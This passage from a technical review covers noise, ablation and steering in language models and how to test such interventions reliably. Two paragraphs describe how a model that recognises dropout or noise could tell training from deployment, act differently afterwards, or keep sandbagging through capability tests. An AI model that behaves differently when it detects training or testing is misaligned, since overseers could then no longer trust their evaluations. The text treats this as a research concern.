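*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies phrases that make a model change language. Adding Gaussian noise was supposed to produce ordinary English for comparison, but in six of ten test cases it produced repeated characters, code fragments or other broken text. The main structural findings stayed the same when neutral words replaced the noise, but the noisy comparison could still have inflated the percentages.

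### Graded damage and aphasia

Noise too weak to produce broken text can still cause recognisable errors, which researchers can compare with those of people who have language disorders. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, with 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke. The model and the patients named the objects in the same 175 pictures.

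They put multiplicative noise in the model's weights, replacing each affected weight w with

w′ = w(1 + ε)

where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They changed one of the model's 40 layers at a time, affecting between 10% and 100% of its hidden units, with σ from 1.1 to 2.0. Fifty random draws for each setting gave about 37 million naming attempts.

These σ values aren't comparable with those in the sandbagging experiments. Additive noise with σ = 0.01 typically changes a weight of 0.02 by about 0.01, while multiplicative noise with σ = 1.1 typically changes it by about 0.022, which is more than its original size. The multiplicative noise flips the sign of about 18% of the affected weights at σ = 1.1 and about 31% at σ = 2.0.

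For each type of response, Yang and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure whether the pictures that most often produced it in patients also did so in the model. The correlation is 1 if the pictures have the same order in both and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Response to a picture of a cat | Example | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | "cat" | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
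| related in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| related in meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| unrelated word | "chair" | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| non-word that sounds similar | "cag" | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| no response | – | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| real word that sounds similar | "mat" | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| invented word that sounds different | "florp" | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

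Before looking at the patients' data, Yang and colleagues predicted that the last two types would not match. People retrieve a word's meaning and then assemble its sounds, and damage to the second stage can turn "cat" into "mat". LLaVA produces written tokens and has no separate stage for assembling sounds. Yang and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the two stages are distinct in people.

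The division between matching and non-matching errors is not sharp, because the confidence interval for errors related in meaning overlaps with those for both non-matching types. A correlation can be significantly above zero without being significantly higher than one that isn't. Similar-sounding non-words also matched, although they involve sound. Yang and colleagues suggest that the same pictures are hard for both patients and the model, but for different reasons.

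Difficulty explains only about 10–25% of the variation between pictures (correlations of 0.32 to 0.50). Some differences came from the images, since the model misidentified simple objects that patients could name, such as a ball or a rake.

The match depended on the noise. The correlation for correct answers was 0.13 without noise and 0.57 at the best noise setting. Four smaller models also showed a correlation after noise was added, but it was weaker, at 0.21 to 0.27. The tests of those models can't show whether the different types of error would separate in the same way.

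The model and the patients also failed differently. On 117 of the 175 pictures, both most often failed by giving no response. On another 45, patients most often produced a non-word, a similar-sounding word or an invented word, while the model still most often gave no response. No other type of error was the most common for both on any picture.

Patients with more severe aphasia tended to match higher noise levels, but less closely. Among 68 patients with at least four test sessions, improvement over time wasn't significantly associated with a drop in the best-matching noise level. Noise may therefore imitate some effects of damage at one moment without reproducing how people recover.

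#### Why they used noise instead of zeroing

Yang and colleagues preferred noise to zeroing because noise weakens a signal without removing it and lets them increase the damage gradually. They also argued that noise preserves the statistical structure of the weights, and that applying it layer by layer shows where errors arise.

The case for damaging a model gradually is reasonable. Zeroing a unit is all or nothing, although researchers can vary how many units they zero. Scaling activations by an α between 0 and 1 is another gradual method. Zeroing and scaling can also target a single layer.

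The claim about statistical structure is weaker at these noise levels. Multiplicative noise leaves the expected value of each weight unchanged, but it increases the typical size of the weights by a factor of √(1 + σ²), which is 1.49 at σ = 1.1 and 2.24 at σ = 2.0. Many weights also change sign, so the noise does more than weaken connections. The study doesn't directly compare noise with zeroing and scaling, so it doesn't show whether the match with patients depends on noise.

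The effect of noise depended heavily on which layer it was added to. With noise in the earliest layers, the model gave correct answers only about 25% of the time and no response about 55% of the time. With noise in the last layer, about 80% of its answers were correct, probably because few later computations depended on the damaged values. Noise in layer 22 matched patients' correct answers most closely, and the model still made many kinds of error.

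### Can models recognise noise in their activations?

Researchers who add noise usually assume that a model's behaviour changes because the noise disrupts a computation. The model might also respond to the noise as information. Fornasiere and colleagues tested this possibility by perturbing one sentence in a prompt and asking the model about it afterwards.

The researchers used eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters and applied either Gaussian noise or dropout to the sentence's activations, leaving the weights unchanged.

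In the first test, the prompt contained two sentences and a question about which one was perturbed. Accuracy was at chance or below without a perturbation, but with a strong enough perturbation it reached about 80% or more in every model and 100% in most. Most models could also locate a perturbation with 90% accuracy when the sentence had only three tokens.

The models don't seem to have simply chosen the perturbed sentence whatever the question. Fornasiere and colleagues tested this by asking questions such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always chose the perturbed sentence would have been right half the time, but every model answered at least 95% of these questions correctly over a range of strengths at which it could also locate the perturbation. Most models' choices also couldn't be explained by the perturbed sentence seeming less probable as text.

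The useful noise range was σ = 0.001 to 0.004 in Mistral-Small-24B and 0.14 to 0.27 in Seed-OSS-36B. This is another example of why an absolute intervention strength doesn't transfer from one model to another.

In the second test, models saw only one sentence and had to say whether it had been perturbed. Without a perturbation, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest level in each model's range, most models answered yes to at least 66% of sentences with dropout and at least 96% of those with Gaussian noise. They rarely gave a false yes to unrelated questions, such as whether the sentence was in French, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

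This ability seems to begin early in training. Olmo3.1-32B could already locate perturbations better than chance after pre-training, and its accuracy exceeded 95% after every later stage, but it rarely reported a perturbation when shown a single sentence. Later training had made it less likely to say yes whenever the answer was unclear, so a model may deny a perturbation even when its activations contain signs of it.

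#### Telling dropout from Gaussian noise

Identifying the kind of perturbation was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate for both kinds as the perturbation grew stronger. Qwen3-32B strongly preferred the answer "dropout":

| Perturbation applied | Correct at the weakest level | Correct at the strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| dropout | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.4% | 14.5% |
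| average of the two | 50.1% | 56.8% |

The 99.0% is therefore weak evidence by itself. The rise in accuracy for both perturbations is stronger evidence, because a growing preference for one answer couldn't produce it. When the choices were "masking" and "jitter", which mean roughly the same as dropout and noise, Qwen3-32B had almost no initial preference and correctly identified strong noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced a similar pattern in either Qwen model.

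Most models improved when the prompt included labelled examples of both perturbations, and three averaged above 75% accuracy. Llama3.1-8B stayed near chance. The two Qwen models learned less well when the labels were swapped, which suggests that they already associated the correct words with the two perturbations. How they acquired that association is unknown. According to their published descriptions, none of the eight models was exposed to either perturbation in training.

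Models don't detect every random change. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* added a steering vector at one of ten tokens and asked models to locate it, with "none" as another possible answer. Three models located vectors for meaningful concepts with average accuracies of 44% to 66%, but located random vectors of the same length less often than the 10% expected from guessing among the positions. Answering "none" counted as wrong, which could explain a score below chance. The study also perturbed one token at one layer, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed a whole sentence, usually at every layer.

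#### If behaviour depends on noticing the change

Developers sometimes use dropout during training but normally turn it off when people use the model. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model that can recognise dropout could use it to tell training from ordinary use. It could then give the answer that training rewards and behave differently later. Their experiments show that some models have the signal needed to do this, but not that any model uses it this way.

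A model's ability to recognise noise could also interfere with tests for sandbagging. If the model takes noise as a sign that researchers are testing it, it might therefore keep underperforming, even if the noise would otherwise have disrupted that behaviour. Taylor and colleagues warn more generally that a model with a deliberate strategy might resist attempts to bring out its abilities. A model could also change its behaviour because it noticed a perturbation, and researchers might wrongly conclude that they had damaged the mechanism behind that behaviour.

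Noise in the weights affects every token and may also damage the computation that would recognise it. There is little evidence yet about how serious this problem is. Fornasiere and colleagues did not test whether models can recognise this kind of noise. They left the question itself unperturbed, so the models had a clean part of the prompt in which to process the signal, and they read only the model's most likely next token.

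## How reliable are the behaviour changes, and how should one be tested?

Most of the experiments described so far measured a behaviour in a few models, on one set of prompts and at a few doses. An effect that is real under those conditions can shrink, disappear or reverse under others:

- Prompts: neurons chosen on one kind of question may not affect the behaviour on another.
- Random seeds: the result may depend on which answers the model happened to sample, or on which random neurons served as the control.
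- Doses: a different scaling factor α, or a different number of neurons, may have the opposite effect.
- Models: another model, or another version of the same one, may respond differently.
- Length: a change in the first word of an answer may not last through a long answer.

### New prompts, longer answers and other doses

*How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) tests steering vectors for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One behaviour is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. To test whether the vectors work on new prompts, the study built sycophancy vectors from questions about one subject (politics or research on language processing) and applied them to questions about the other. Answers shifted in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only nine. Where a vector clearly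 worked on its own subject, a median of 46.5% of the effect carried over to the other subject.

The study chose its doses using questions with two possible answers, then applied them while the models wrote free text. Another language model scored this text from 0 to 4 for the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Not steered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
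| refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal, and steering against hallucination didn't reduce hallucination. The scores also leave out 12 of 288 sets of responses, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one response in each set never ended. The scores for that model therefore don't reflect this side effect.

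Experiments on neurons have the same weakness if they score only how an answer begins. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) used questions that require an intermediate answer, such as the name of *The Lion King*'s main character. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons made Qwen3-1.7B begin with the intermediate answer on 9 of 11 questions, but this count doesn't show whether the model then gave the right answer. Across the three models tested, zeroing a group of 12 neurons lowered the right answer's logit by a median of 5.4 and raised the intermediate answer's by only 2.7, which looks more like disruption than a switch between answers.

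Long answers also give a model more chances to produce broken text. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), ablating sparse autoencoder features made 12.7% of Gemma's responses and 14.1% of Llama's repetitive or otherwise broken, about twice the rates for random features. Ablating heads or neurons did not raise the rate. Excluding the broken responses changed the measured effects of ablating the features by at most 0.11 points on a five-point scale, so broken text didn't explain the behaviour change.

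Even the direction of an effect can depend on how many neurons are zeroed. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) zeroed growing numbers of selected neurons in one layer and scored the literary quality of the model's text. Zeroing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4% and zeroing five lowered it by 8.0%, but zeroing ten raised it by 10.8% and zeroing 50 raised it by 25.7%. A test that used only one of these numbers could therefore suggest either that the neurons support literary style or that they hinder it, depending on the number chosen.

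### Results across many models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of reliability across models, though it covers related methods rather than zeroing, scaling or noise. It tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies of these methods had used only a few models.

Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, try to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word, without examples in the prompt. To use a function vector, researchers sum the average outputs of selected attention heads and add the result to the residual stream. To use a task vector, they replace the residual stream at one layer with its value from a prompt that contains examples. Da Silva and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with the model's normal accuracy when given five examples.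 The table shows the percentage of model and task combinations that reached each level of accuracy.

| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| at least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| at least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| at least 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Even these figures are optimistic. The search took the highest score from many combinations of layer, strength and number of heads, and used only 50 word pairs per task for function vectors, so some of the best settings probably scored well by chance.

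The third method, DoLa, compares the predictions of an early layer with those of the last layer, without changing any activations. This is meant to favour facts that emerge in later layers. Of ten models tested, DoLa raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness for two, left it unchanged for five and lowered it for three. The largest gain, from 26% to 32%, was for Llama 7B, and the original study tested only Llama models.

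Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' sizes, attention types and other design features but found no pattern that explained which models responded. The best layer varied with both the model and the task. A researcher who scales neurons will therefore probably need to search again in each new model. Reusing the same neurons in a later version of one model is safer, but their effect may weaken. In *CRANE* (2026), language-specific neurons found in the base version of Llama 2 7B kept only part of their effect in the chat version.

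### Matched random controls

A drop in performance after ablation doesn't show that the researcher chose the right units, because ablating other units might have lowered it just as much. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models on English and one of 15 other languages. They selected the 5% of units that responded most strongly to grammatical English sentences, zeroed them and measured how often the models still preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. They repeated the test with five random sets of units.

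When Issam and colleagues zeroed entries in the output of whole layers, zeroing the selected entries harmed performance about as much as zeroing random ones. Without this random control, the drop would have looked like evidence that the selected entries handle grammar. Zeroing selected units inside the attention and MLP blocks had a more specific effect. It lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units.

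The result for whole layers also depended on the prompt. When a translation preceded the sentence, zeroing the selected entries caused a drop of nearly 5%, more than zeroing the selected units inside the blocks did. Issam and colleagues suggest that the translation moves grammatical processing to the last layers, so no later layers can compensate for the zeroing.

Tests on attention heads need more than one random set for comparison, as did the tests on neurons by Qin and colleagues. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) ablated attention heads that seemed to help a Pythia model continue sequences, and accuracy fell by 38 percentage points. Ablating each of ten random sets from the same layers lowered accuracy by 21 points on average, but individual results ranged from a 73-point fall to a 1-point gain. In another model, however, heads chosen for the name task had 34 times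 the average effect of random heads.

The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of B random sets do at least as much as the chosen set, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

With ten random sets of heads for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. With 99 it is 0.01. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,000 random sets to test five heads that seemed to help GPT-2 small copy words. On examples not used to choose the five heads, zeroing them had a larger effect than zeroing any random set (p = 0.001). But the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Having a larger effect than random heads doesn't show that the heads serve only one task.

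Huang also found an error in existing code that no control of this kind would reveal. The code zeroed part of an attention block's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads, so it didn't remove any single head. The effects it measured correlated at only 0.057 with those from correct ablation, and the two methods had no heads in common among the five each ranked most important.

Controls should match the chosen units in activity as well as in number and layer. Zeroing a neuron that is almost always near zero changes little, so the effect of zeroing any active set would look unusual next to a random set full of such neurons. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), which ablated neurons in speech-processing models, added activity-matched sets for this reason. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) matched sparse autoencoder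 features by how often and how strongly they were active. Ablating 26 features linked to self-correction lowered its rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating matched random features raised it to 4.2%.

### Choosing a dose within a capability limit

A behaviour–capability frontier shows the largest behaviour change available for each permitted loss of ability. *How Far Can You Steer?* estimated one for steering vectors in these steps:

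1. Build a vector and choose a layer using only questions about the behaviour.
2. At that layer, measure how each dose changes the behaviour and accuracy on three multiple-choice tests.
3. Reject a dose if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval on any test allows a loss greater than the limit.
4. Choose the remaining dose with the largest behaviour change, or leave the model unsteered if no dose qualifies.
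5. Freeze that choice and test both behaviour and accuracy on new questions.

There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable dose | Behaviour change and limit both confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behaviour changes were reliable, averaging 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose doses and 12.4 on new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets. Random vectors had almost no effect on the behaviour, even when they disturbed unrelated prompts equally. The capability limits were harder to confirm. With a limit of 1 point, 23 of the 24 doses still changed the behaviour, but only nine stayed within the limit.

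Some of those failures may reflect uncertainty rather than damage. Suppose a dose turns 2% of 1,500 answers from wrong to right and another 2% from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval extends to a loss of just over 1 percentage point, so the dose fails.

Staying within the limit on three tests also didn't prevent damage to other abilities. On average, the doses chosen for the 3-point limit raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.63% and lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 10.24 points. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, so the fall was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases, but the average fall is still a serious concern.

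The same procedure can be used for zeroing and scaling, with α or the number of neurons as the dose, although the success rates may differ. Researchers would need to test every dose they might use because, as with the critical neurons, a smaller change can do more harm than a larger one. They could also adapt one of the study's controls by shuffling the labels on the example texts and selecting neurons again. If the new neurons change the behaviour just as much, the original labels did not matter.

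### A measured trade-off

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, measured the trade-off between steering's intended effect and the disturbance it causes. Preference training raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-1.5B follows a passage that contradicts its stored knowledge from 46.7% to 75.9%. They then steered the model without preference training and calculated how much of that gain each steering strength recovered, with a KL divergence limit of 0.1.

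| Steering dose | Follows the passage | Share of the training gain | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 0% | 0 |
| 20 | 56.9% | 35.0% | 0.076 |
| 30 | 58.4% | 40.0% | 0.170 |
| 40 | 56.2% | 32.5% | 0.303 |

A dose of 20 was the largest that passed every side-effect check. Raising it to 30 more than doubled the KL divergence and added another 5% of the training gain. On a test of only 137 questions, that extra gain is two answers, too small a difference to tell which dose is more effective. The reason to prefer the smaller dose is its lower KL divergence.

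A dose of 20 may have had side effects even though it passed the checks. Accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions fell from 42.3% to 40.0%. Gupta and Gupta counted this as a pass because the fall was only about one standard error. A fall that small could easily be chance, but it could also be a real loss of accuracy.

### What "no change" can hide

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

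1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 70% accuracy on 500 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.21/500) = 0.040, or 4 percentage points. The perturbed model's score has a similar margin. For the difference between two independent scores, the margin is √2 times as large, or 5.7 points. A 5-point loss could therefore count as "no significant change". By the same calculation, the MMLU result for the steered Qwen model is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 2.0.

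Comparing answers question by question gives a narrower range. Some questions are hard for both versions of a model, and a paired comparison ignores this shared difficulty. Suppose 20 of the 500 questions are right only before the perturbation and 11 are right only after it. Accuracy falls from 70% to 68.2%. If b is the number of answers lost and c the number gained, the standard error of the change is

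√( [(b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)²] / n )

Here it is 1.1 points, so the margin is 2.2.

| Comparison | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| unpaired | −1.8 points | −7.5 to +3.9 |
| paired | −1.8 points | −4.0 to +0.4 |

The paired comparison rules out losses larger than 4 points, but not smaller ones. To claim that a perturbation is harmless, a researcher should decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. With a limit of 2 points, this result would fail even though the change isn't statistically significant.

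*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of questions such a comparison needs. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions. If 6.2% of answers change, as in the earlier example, detecting a 2-point loss takes about 1,200.

Sampling several answers to each question also helps, because it averages out the model's randomness. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest significant difference on a set of 164 programming problems for models that solve about half of them. It was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over several answers. These figures are for comparisons between different models. A lightly perturbed model usually agrees with the original on more questions than two different models do, so pairing should help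 even more.

Error bars can also be too narrow. Several questions about the same passage don't provide independent evidence, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small, so the true margins would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

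More questions won't help detect a drop in ability if the score is already as low as it can go. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The log-probability of the right answer could still fall, which makes it a better measure in such cases.

### A worked test plan

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer has found 40 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model that are unusually active when the model gives up a correct answer because a user objects. The developer wants to weaken these neurons without harming the model's other abilities.

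The target measure is the share of correct answers that the model gives up. The developer counts broken or irrelevant responses separately, so that a collapse isn't mistaken for an improvement. The measure needs to be this specific because, as the dispute over hallucination neurons shows, a change in compliance is not the same as a change in accuracy. The developer also decides in advance that, on every other test, the 95% interval must exclude a loss of more than 2 percentage points. Separate sets of questions are used to choose the neurons, choose the dose and confirm the final result.

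Each set stays the same at every dose and contains only questions that the original model answers correctly. Gupta and Gupta found that one estimated effect shrank from 16.2 points to 4.0 when the perturbation could affect which answers counted.

Before the sweep, the developer checks that the hook changes only the 40 neurons and that α = 1 reproduces the original output exactly. The sweep uses 400 questions for the target behaviour and 2,000 multiple-choice questions for general knowledge.

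| Scaling factor α | Correct answers given up | Change in general knowledge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – |
| 0.75 | 36% | 0.0 points (−0.6 to +0.6) |
| 0.5 | 29% | −0.4 points (−1.2 to +0.4) |
| 0.25 | 24% | −1.1 points (−2.2 to 0.0) |
| 0 | 21% | −3.5 points (−5.0 to −2.0) |

Zeroing changes the behaviour most, but the loss it causes clearly exceeds the limit. At α = 0.25 the estimated loss is 1.1 points, but the interval includes losses above 2 points. The developer therefore chooses α = 0.5 and freezes it.

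On 400 new questions, the model gives up 41% of its correct answers without the change and 31% with it. With the change, it keeps 52 answers that it otherwise gives up, and gives up 12 that it otherwise keeps. The paired interval for the 10-point fall is 6.2 to 13.8 points, so the effect holds on new questions.

For the random control, the developer draws 99 sets of 40 neurons from the same layers, with similar typical activations, and halves the activations in each set. The largest fall is 6 points, so p = 1/100 = 0.01. The developer also checks how much the sets change the output on unrelated prompts. If the chosen neurons cause a much larger KL divergence on those prompts than the random sets do, a fairer control would scale the random sets more strongly until the divergence matches. Also testing neurons chosen for other behaviours would give something like a specificity gap.

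The off-target tests include abilities that were not used to choose the dose, such as writing long answers, refusing harmful requests and solving mathematics problems step by step. On 600 mathematics problems, accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. The model loses 48 correct answers and gains 24, which gives an interval of 1.2 to 6.8 points for the loss. The perturbation therefore fails the 2-point limit, although it passed on general knowledge.

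The developer should report the failure, add mathematics to the tests used to choose a dose, and confirm the new choice on fresh problems. If the developer instead tried other doses on the same 600 problems until one passed, that pass could be luck.

Finally, the developer repeats the procedure in a second model, including the neuron selection and the dose sweep, because doses don't carry over reliably between models. In the second model, the share of correct answers given up falls by 3 percentage points, with an interval from a 6.8-point fall to a 0.8-point rise. This doesn't confirm the effect, though a useful one is still possible. For now, the developer can claim that halving the activations of these 40 neurons makes the first model less likely to give up correct answers, but also measurably worse at mathematics.
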